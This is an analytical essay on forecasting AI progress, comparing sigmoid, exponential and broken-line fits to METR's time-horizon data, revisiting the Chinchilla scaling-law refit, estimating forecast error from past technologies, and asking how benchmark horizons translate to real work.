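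According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, as each type of aircraft engine reached its limit, engineers generally replaced it with a better one, until the air speed record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h.

In the fitted version, the base sigmoid has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. As Ge and colleagues say, whether progress actually flattens depends on whether there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which the curve can't predict.

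They also prove a theorem about a simpler version, in which k evenly spaced sigmoids are multiplied together. The product grows like e^(kx) before the first inflection point, slows as it passes each one, and stays above a quarter of its ceiling after the last. On a logarithmic axis, such a curve can only become less steep. The simple version therefore can't reproduce METR's chart, which became steeper around 2024, but the fitted version can because its reasoning factor stays near 1 until reasoning models arrive.

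### How the forecasts turned out

METR published a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. That is slightly above the sigmoid's ceiling, but the fit didn't include the model. Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of 12 hours, and even the bottom of its 95% range, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

Astral Codex Ten ranks the fit first in a list of sigmoids that people announced too early. Official forecasts of solar power and birth rates rank next, because they kept predicting that a trend was about to level off when it wasn't.

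The exponential didn't do well either. The table extrapolates from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, using the long-run and recent doubling times that Greenblatt gave that month.

| Forecast | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | under 4.6 hours | under 4.6 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 210 days | 4.2 hours | 11 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 135 days | 5.8 hours | 25 hours |
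| METR's estimate for leading models | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

All three forecasts were too low. In February, the sigmoid and the slow exponential were about equally wrong, so Opus 4.6 alone gave no reason to prefer either. By November, the sigmoid was too low by a factor of nearly nine and the slow exponential by a factor of about four. The 40 hours depend on METR's new tasks, but an error large enough to make the sigmoid's forecast correct is hard to imagine. The product of sigmoids is harder to judge because its plateau was due only in the second half of 2026. METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months shows no sign of a plateau so far.

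This counts against one of the paper's claims more than the other. Its stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible. That modest claim still holds, since a sigmoid with a higher ceiling would still fit. But the abstract also states that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", and over the next nine months horizons grew faster than the exponential.

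### Four trajectories through the same data

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the modest claim more carefully. It uses item-response theory to estimate the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend over time together, from METR's data up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. The paper fits the trend separately with a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling.

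All four fitted about equally well. Their Brier scores were the same to three decimal places, and a score for predicting held-out results barely separated them. The dates at which they reach a 50% horizon of one month or of 125 years are very different. (The author takes 125 years from a forecast by the group AI Futures, as a threshold for automating programming.)

| Trend in ability | One month: average date and 95% range | 125 years: average date and 95% range |
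|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| With a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months. Going from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings, which takes nearly four years at that rate. On the quadratic, each doubling is shorter than the last, so the same increase takes about two years.

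Each 95% range assumes that its own curve is correct. Someone who published only the straight line would report a range of 28 months for the 125-year date. The three growing curves together cover 63 months, and the fourth adds the possibility that the date never arrives. Even these ranges are too narrow, as the author says, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

The shape of the curve matters more here than a large error in its level. According to the reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons are much too long, because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty and the hard ones pull down the success rate. For the newest model at the time, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for a random task. METR's staff dispute the 5-minute figure. But even using 5 minutes instead of 110, a 22-fold difference,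 delays the straight-line forecast by only 20 months. Switching from the straight line to the quadratic moves the forecast date for a 125-year horizon by 31 months.

A commenter from METR objected that the organisation has data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a power law bending slightly upwards would fit the whole period best. The author then refitted all four curves to the full data and still found little difference between them. Data from the older models showed a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. Korenblit then fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. The best breakpoint was in early 2024, where the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. This broken line received 64% of the weight when a statistical method combined the candidate curves to get the best predictions. So perhaps none of the original four was the best choice, although a breakpoint picked after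 seeing the data is also an extra parameter.

### The Chinchilla refit

Even people who agree on the formula can get different curves from the same data. The Chinchilla law is the standard example. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used three methods to work out how to divide a compute budget between model size (p) and training text (d). In the third, they fitted loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ to over 400 training runs.

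Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat that fit. They didn't have the raw data, so they recovered data for 240 runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour.

| | DeepMind's fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 |
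| Exponent for training text | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The last row matters most for spending because it affects how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. DeepMind's own Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At 70 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with about 37 billion parameters.

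DeepMind's program searched for the parameters with the smallest error, but it stopped before finding them because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The averages were so small that the program treated further improvement as zero. The paper also rounded the exponent for training text from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

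The early stop also made the result look very precise. To get an error range, the researchers repeated the fit on resampled data, but the program stopped near its starting point each time, so the estimates hardly differed. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

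With the exact exponent restored, the two fits are hard to tell apart on a plot, but their recommended ratios of tokens to parameters still differ by a factor of more than three. DeepMind's advice remained sound because its other two methods had given about 20 tokens per parameter, and the refit agrees with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and also found that the advice remained sound.

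### Choices that change a scaling law

Most scaling-law papers would be difficult to check in this way. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 of them. Of these, 45 fitted a scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and only 19 shared their analysis code. Most did nothing meaningful to validate the result.

The three researchers then fitted scaling laws to three sets of training runs, changing one decision at a time. The experiments show why their checklist for authors includes each of its four parts.

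| Part of the checklist | What authors should report | What happened in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The equation, its variables and its assumptions | The form from the 2020 scaling-law paper kept recommending a single token of training data |
| Training | Number and sizes of models, amount of text, settings | Leaving out the largest models shifted the recommended ratio of text to size a lot |
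| Data collection | Which saved copies of each model, which metric, any adjustments | Adding copies from mid-training sometimes made the fit more stable, but not reliably |
| Fitting | Error measure, algorithm, starting values, dropped points | Starting from DeepMind's published values led back to nearly the same values, although another start gave a better fit |

In one experiment, fitting the law only to models with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave an optimal ratio below 18 at large budgets. Fitting it only to models with at least 22 gave an optimal ratio above 22. Someone who believes a certain ratio is best, and trains models only near it, may well get a law that confirms that belief.

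Li and colleagues also advise against the common shortcut of taking logarithms and fitting a straight line. Errors in loss can stay the same size as the loss falls, and logarithms then exaggerate the errors at small values. If the loss is 0.50 above its floor, a measurement error of 0.01 changes that gap by 2%, but if the loss is only 0.02 above the floor, the same error changes the gap by 50%. The case for logarithms on METR's chart still holds, because errors in horizons grow with the horizon and logarithms make them about equal.

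### Curves with bends

A plain power law can't describe a score that stays flat and then improves. Broken scaling laws can, because they join several power laws with smooth bends. With a single bend, the formula for an error y is

y = b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

When both axes are logarithmic, the slope is −c₀ well before x = d and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. The parameter f sets how gradual the bend is. With c₀ = 0.02 and c₁ = 0.28, each tenfold increase in x lowers the error by about 5% well before the bend and by about half well after it.

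Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended this to several inputs at once, such as model size, amount of text and training steps. They fitted their law and several others to smaller runs and tested them on larger ones. Their law was the most accurate on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. They tested the plain Chinchilla form on eight of the language tasks, and it was not the most accurate on any of them.

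The new law seems to extrapolate better because it has built-in restrictions, for example on how a curve approaches its limit, that stop it from bending where the data give no reason to. Greater flexibility doesn't explain the difference, because three of the rivals could match any curve that the new law can, given enough bends, but they extrapolated worse overall. On a set of common-sense questions, one of these three was off by about 30%, while the plain Chinchilla form was off by 5% and the new law by 1%.

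No formula can find a bend that lies too far beyond the data. In the example above, if the bend is gradual (f = 1), a model at a tenth of the distance to it has an error 2.6% below the straight line, which a careful experiment could detect. If the bend is sharp (f = 0.25), the difference is 0.0007%, which is too small for any experiment to detect. Caballero and colleagues found the same limit in a noiseless simulation, where they needed points close enough to a bend to predict what happens after it.

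### Fitting and comparing several curves

1. **Fit several curves to the same points.** For a chart over time, try at least an exponential, a sigmoid and a line with one bend. Give the number of parameters for each.
2. **Choose the error measure first, and use it for every curve.** If the uncertainty is a percentage of the value, as with time horizons, use logarithms. If it is about the same size everywhere, use the raw numbers. Start the search from many different values, and be suspicious of an error range that seems too narrow for the number of points.
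3. **Hold out the newest or largest models.** Random held-out points lie between the others, so they mostly test how well a curve fills gaps. Fit the curves to models released before 2025, say, and score them on those released afterwards, then repeat with other cut-off dates. Use the same method to decide how many bends to allow.
4. **Show every forecast that is still in the running.** Draw all the curves that did about equally well on the held-out models, each with its range, up to the same date. For a sigmoid, show the range of ceilings that fit.
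5. **Work out when the curves will separate.** An exponential is twice as high as the matching sigmoid when the sigmoid reaches half its ceiling. If single measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, no model before that point can decide between them, and it helps to tell readers roughly when one could.

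## Extending the curve: how far a trend can be trusted

Even if METR's time horizons grow exponentially and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, a forecast still depends heavily on the doubling time. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon t months after February 2026 is 12 × 2^(t/d) hours.

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
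| 7 months | 39 hours | 130 hours | 420 hours |
| 4 months | 96 hours | 770 hours | 6,100 hours |
| 3.6 months | 121 hours | 1,220 hours | 12,300 hours |

All three of these doubling times come from METR's data. At 40 hours a week, the two-year forecasts range from about three weeks of work to about seven months.

An error in the starting value does less harm than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon was 6 hours, every number in the table halves, no matter how far ahead the forecast is. An error in the doubling time compounds, so the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 3 after one year and 29 after three. ErnestScribbler could not move the doubling time by more than 10%, but even a 10% change either way from 3.6 months gives two-year forecasts ranging from 800 to 2,040 hours.

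It is easier to forecast when a trend will reach a given level than what level it will reach by a given date. Going from 12 hours to a working month (167 hours) takes 3.8 doublings, which is 14 months at the fastest pace in the table and 27 at the slowest. Those waiting times differ by a factor of 2, while the forecast levels two years ahead differ by a factor of 9.

### Forecast errors in 53 other technologies

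One way to get an honest range is to check how far similar forecasts went wrong in the past. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of products such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by a steady drift μ plus a random shock n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

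The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K. They accumulate, because a bad year shifts the starting point for every later year. Someone who fits a straight line to all the points usually assumes instead that costs will return to the line, however far they have strayed.

To forecast τ years ahead, we take the average of the last m yearly changes as the drift and extend it from the latest point. The forecast can then go wrong for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and τ of them add τK² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m, and extending it over τ years multiplies that variance by τ². Together,

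variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ = m. If we forecast further ahead than our data go back, most of the error comes from not knowing the slope.

Here is a made-up example with half-year steps. Over three years, a time horizon goes through 1, 2, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 1.5 doublings per half-year. The average is 1.5, which is a doubling time of four months, and K is about 0.71 doublings. With m = 6 and a latest horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives:

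| Steps ahead | τ + τ²/6 | Central forecast | Typical error in doublings | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (six months) | 1.17 | 34 hours | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 2 (one year) | 2.67 | 96 hours | 1.15 | 2.2 |
| 4 (two years) | 6.67 | 770 hours | 1.83 | 3.5 |
| 6 (three years) | 12 | 6,100 hours | 2.45 | 5.5 |

Six changes are also too few to pin down K, so Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution, which is wider than a bell curve. For the two-year forecast, this gives an 80% range of roughly 120 to 5,000 hours and a 95% range of 30 to 20,000. (On METR's real chart, part of the scatter is measurement noise, which does not accumulate, so the method would make the range somewhat too wide. It would also start from the latest dot, which may be a bad one.)

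Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data, making a forecast at each point from the previous five yearly changes. The data for their 53 technologies allowed 8,212 such forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. The errors grew with τ about as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what it predicts. This seems to be because good years tend to follow good years, and the fit became close once the model allowed for this. Doubling the variance in the example above would widen the 80% range to between 55 and 11,000 hours.

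The backtest also gives some support for trusting long trends. Errors shrank as the forecasters used more history, up to the 16 years they tried, so the older data still helped. For solar panels, the model used 33 yearly changes in cost and a downward drift of about 10% a year. It gave about a 5% chance that a panel would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

There are two reasons to expect extrapolation to do worse for AI. First, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster decades ago could not have known which ones to drop, so the test makes extrapolation look safer than it was. Second, the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, and METR's horizons now grow tenfold a year. The cost of DNA sequencing, which fell fastest, dropped by a factor of about 2.3 a year,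 and its typical yearly shock was as large as its typical yearly progress.

Putting production on the horizontal axis instead of time would probably not have helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on dates with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

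### The case for expecting continuation

The blogger Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that we should expect a trend we don't understand to continue for a while. It will end at some point, but usually not when a forecaster starts to feel that it has gone too far. He lists cases, including birth rates and solar power, where official forecasters wrongly predicted year after year that a trend was about to level off.

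Extending the exponential curve for solar power overestimated its growth, although official forecasts had been too low. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated that growth and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, though they had warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does. Electricity from all sources is only about a fifth of the energy that people use, so solar would have to supply as much energy as all the world's electricity by next year, and it is nowhere near that.

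For a trend we know nothing about, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule that things last about as long again as they already have. If AI's "scaling era" began in 2019, it was seven years old when he wrote, and he puts the chance that it ends within two more years at 22%.

The figure follows from assuming that we come across the trend at a random moment in its life. If a is the trend's age and L is the total length it will eventually reach, then a/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within x years if L is less than a + x, which means that a/L is greater than a/(a + x). The probability of that is 1 − a/(a + x). With a = 7 and x = 2, it is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

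The same formula gives even odds that the trend lasts another seven years, a 5% chance that it ends within about four months, and a 5% chance that it lasts more than 133 years. That is an extremely wide forecast. The answer also depends on what we count as the trend:

| Trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress since GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 | 18% |
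| The scaling era since 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| The faster growth of time horizons since early 2024 | 2.5 | 44% |
| The faster fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026 | 0.75 | 73% |

Lindy's law is a fairly good reason to expect AI to keep improving, but a poor reason to expect time horizons to keep doubling every 3.6 months. The 22% chance of the trend ending covers any change of pace, including a speed-up, so it is not the chance of a plateau.

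The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People look at METR's chart because it has been rising steeply, and hardly anybody discusses a trend in its first uneventful months. If we notice trends only in the second half of their lives, a/L lies between 0.5 and 1, and the chance that the trend ends within two years doubles to 44%.

### Naming what would stop it

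Most things that double soon stop doubling. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls forgetting this the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby that doubled its weight in four months and kept doubling at that rate would weigh a trillion pounds shortly after its twelfth birthday. Marcus uses the joke to criticize readers of METR's chart and a forecast that Anthropic will have two trillion dollars of revenue in 2030.

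The joke works because we have all seen adults and know roughly how large babies grow, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI. Marcus suggests that energy or chips might run short, and that training aimed at software benchmarks or methods that rely on a computer checking the answer might stop working. These are all plausible, but he gives no date for any of them. His argument therefore supports the claim that the doubling will stop, which Alexander also accepts, but provides little evidence about whether it will stop before 2028 or after 2035.

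Alexander wants sceptics to explain their model of AI progress or else accept Lindy's law. It seems fair to ask somebody who extends the line by four years to explain their model too, including what drives the trend, how fast that input is growing, and how long it can keep growing.

Such questions sometimes have a numerical answer. Suppose a company uses 5% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and scores rise because this compute grows tenfold a year while total compute grows fourfold. The share then grows 2.5-fold a year, to 12.5%, 31% and 78%, and would pass 100% after a little more than three years. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total. If each tenfold increase added ten points, the gain from this source would drop from ten points a year to six. A forecaster who knew the share could have predicted roughly when this slowdown would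 come.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project has tried to put dates on a slowdown of this kind. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes how AI might go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group calculated that at the pace observed so far, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. It also expects training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

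### Has the pace changed?

Everything so far assumes that we know the current slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested that assumption on four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a combined index of maths tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the early models' scores, predicted the later scores, then added one more model and repeated. They chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months.

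On the first three measures, progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Two lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit well on individual measures, so the tests did not establish the current rate of growth. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best.

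Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 may differ because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training for. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a bend. The three measures that did bend focus heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check answers, and they are not fully independent of each other. The evidence for a speed-up in those subjects is strong, but it does not establish the same speed-up in others.

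The date of a bend in a trend needs extra care, because analysts usually pick it after seeing the data. If a trend has not changed and an analyst tests one date fixed in advance at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. With ten candidate dates and independent tests, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the correction for simple cases. If the break may fall anywhere in the middle 70% of the data, a shift has to be about 3 standard errors in size to count as significant, instead of about 2.

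Epoch AI's method gives some protection against spurious bends, since a curve with one should predict later models' results badly. Separating reasoning models from others also has a rationale, although nobody would have proposed the split before reasoning models did well. The best protection is to fix the date of the bend and then check it against later models. METR did something close to this in March 2025, when it noted that time horizons for the newest models on its first chart seemed to be doubling every four months instead of every seven. It had very few models to go on, but later ones have fit the faster rate.

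The uneven difficulty of METR's tasks doesn't explain the change. Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so progress should have looked fastest while the leading models were crossing it. They crossed it between GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) and OpenAI's o1 (about 40 minutes, December 2024), doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to the 40 hours reached in November 2026, where progress should have been harder, they doubled every 3.9 months.

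The growth rate of a total can also rise while each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 that triples every year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold. Their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and then 1,270, growing 3.6-fold, 4.8-fold and 6.7-fold. A chart of record-setting models can steepen for the same reason when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

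### A possible feedback loop at Anthropic

The most consequential claim of a speed-up concerns AI that helps to build AI. A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), the comparison period began in March 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times.

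Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

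If the factor of two is right, Anthropic's researchers must have become several times as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that progress comes from more compute and better methods, and that growth in compute has not sped up. If compute used to provide between a third and a half of the progress, methods must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become about six to nine times as productive. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, which also allows for a somewhat smaller speed-up. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the central guess to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

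Better models would then speed up the next round of research further, and the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Unlike most extrapolations, this one has a real mechanism behind it. But it extends a change in slope, which is much harder to measure than the slope itself. The same benchmarks give both a factor of 1.1, which leaves almost nothing to compound, and a factor of 2.9, which leads to an explosion. Models released over the next few months should narrow the range considerably.

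### How past extrapolations turned out

Some early forecasts were far too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. They expected about 13%, but the result was 50%.

METR's March 2025 trend was also too low. The leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. The table projects that horizon forward at two rates: the seven-month doubling time that was METR's main result, and the four-month doubling time of the newest models.

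| | August 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 8 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 38 hours |
| METR's later estimate | 2.3 hours | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

The faster line came very close, but with hindsight we can always find a line that came close. In August 2025 the measured horizon lay between the two lines, and a careful reader could not have chosen between them.

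Other predictions were too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring the horizon to 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read *AI 2027*'s plotted curve as predicting an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and the best models in December were still below an hour.

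One surprising model can strongly shift a forecast. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 made that look much too low, so in March Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. METR's figure for November is about 40 hours, which is above the January forecast, at the edge of its 80% range, and well below the March guess. The comparison is a little unfair because METR's new suite has more open-ended tasks than the one Cotra had in mind.

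*AI 2027* is the best test of a fast forecast because it made so many dated predictions. AI Futures Project graded those for 2025 by pace, where 0.5 means that reality moved half as fast as the scenario. Overall the pace was about 0.65, but the parts differed greatly:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%.
- It had OpenAI's annualised revenue at 18 billion dollars, and it reached about 20 billion.
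- Time horizons moved at 0.66 of the pace of the curve in the published graph. That graph contained an error, and compared with a typical run of the underlying model the pace was 1.04.

On computer use, *Checking in on AI-2027* found the scenario about a month early and three percentage points too high.

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same group, put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9. Part of that rise may come from the group's removal of old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including a clear miss on SWE-bench. The group also names some failed predictions that a pace can't measure. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI projects into one by mid-2026, which has not happened.

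The scenario's prediction about AI research now looks better than it did. It predicted that AI would speed up work on AI software 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, and in early 2026 the group judged that actual progress was behind this. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that at least one company has since caught up or moved ahead. A typical run of the scenario's model also predicted that the 80% horizon for task length would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 70 minutes in February, and ten months of doubling every 3.6 months would raise that to only 8 hours.

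The forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. FutureSearch, which contributed to the original forecast, reports that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms the best engineers slipped to late 2029 during 2025. A few months later, Kokotajlo moved a similar date earlier, to mid-2028, citing METR's shorter doubling times.

Counts of hits are hard to interpret. *AI 2027 tracker* rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track in April 2026. Only 4 were behind, and the other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable, so the share is 51% of all the predictions but 87% of those with a clear verdict. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether 48% is a good record depends on how likely each event seemed beforehand. If a forecaster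 gives ten events an 80% chance each, about two should fail to happen, and if all ten happen, the forecaster was probably too cautious.

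## From the plotted tasks to real work

METR measures time horizons on software and research tasks that a program can mark. Using them to predict which jobs AI will take over requires a second extrapolation, from the plotted tasks to untested ones, and this needs its own evidence. Even a perfect forecast of the curve to 2030 would show only how well the models of 2030 will do on tasks like METR's.

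Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability people infer from it. Suppose an office hires typists by their typing speed, but the job is mostly reading other people's handwriting. The office may get the same result each time it tests an applicant and still hire the wrong person, and a longer test would only measure typing speed more precisely.

### The same model in different domains

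METR has applied its method outside software. In January 2026 it reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use, where a model operates programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. This was partly because models perceived images poorly. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon for software would have one of 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about 2 minutes.

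We can also express such a gap as a delay. If horizons in both domains double every four months, the shorter one takes 21 to 27 months to grow by a factor of 40 to 100. So the same measurement could mean that models are nearly useless for screen work or that they are about two years behind. To tell which, a forecaster has to know how fast the shorter horizon is growing.

A time horizon from one domain can be a poor guide to ability in others. Epoch AI cites a speculative calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who converted chess programs' ratings into time horizons. By that measure, programs of the early 1990s could do tasks that take a person hours or days. Anyone who took this as evidence of general ability would have expected computers of that time to do a day's office work.

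In some domains a horizon may not make sense. SWE-Lancer is a collection of freelance programming jobs with known prices, and OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. If price roughly tracks the hours a job takes, longer jobs were no harder for the model, and there is no length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR's note gives no explanation for this.

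*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models with such uneven abilities "jagged" and proposes describing each model with a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. A profile is harder to plot than one number, but it would stop readers from assuming that a model good at programming is equally good at everything else.

### Tasks that call for judgement

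A model's abilities can also differ within a single field. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information mattered.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included more tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can presumably meet the bar without being useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

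A similar test measured the gap. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. In the final test, the model being tested has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. The team estimates that human researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences, while Claude Fable 5 matched 60%.

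Random guessing would give 50% agreement. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model's result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Human agreement is only 27 points above guessing, and each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A chart of such scores could easily hide a year of real progress or show progress that didn't happen. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The lack of a clear trend in judgement is therefore not evidence that judgement isn't improving.

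There is still good reason to expect slower progress on real work. As METR pointed out in a January note, if a program can grade a task, developers can turn it into a training environment, and they train models heavily on such tasks. A benchmark made of gradable tasks will therefore overstate performance on real work unless it is more realistic than the developers' training environments, which is hard to achieve.

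### Context, reliability and checking

Most emails take less than an hour to write, and models write fluent ones, yet billions of people still write emails as part of their working day. Epoch AI thinks this is mainly because models lack context. Answering an email about a possible job requires knowing whether you want the job and when you are free, and following up on a conversation requires knowing what you talked about. METR's tasks, by contrast, are self-contained, and none of them requires going back and forth with a person.

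Real work also often demands more than 50% reliability. According to METR's note, some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or higher. METR estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks of each length to measure a horizon at 99%. The 3/n rule for zero scores gives the same number when applied to failures, since 3/300 is 1%.

A success rate of 50% can be enough if checking is quick. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, the model succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c minutes. If the person spots every failure and then does the task from scratch, the expected time is

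c + (1 − p) × T

If a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 60 minutes, and the person does the task whenever the model fails, a 10-minute check of the model's work brings the person's expected time down to 40 minutes. With a 30-minute check, the expected time is 60 minutes and the model saves nothing. METR's chart gives the chance of success but not the checking time. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs help half as often, its mistakes may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

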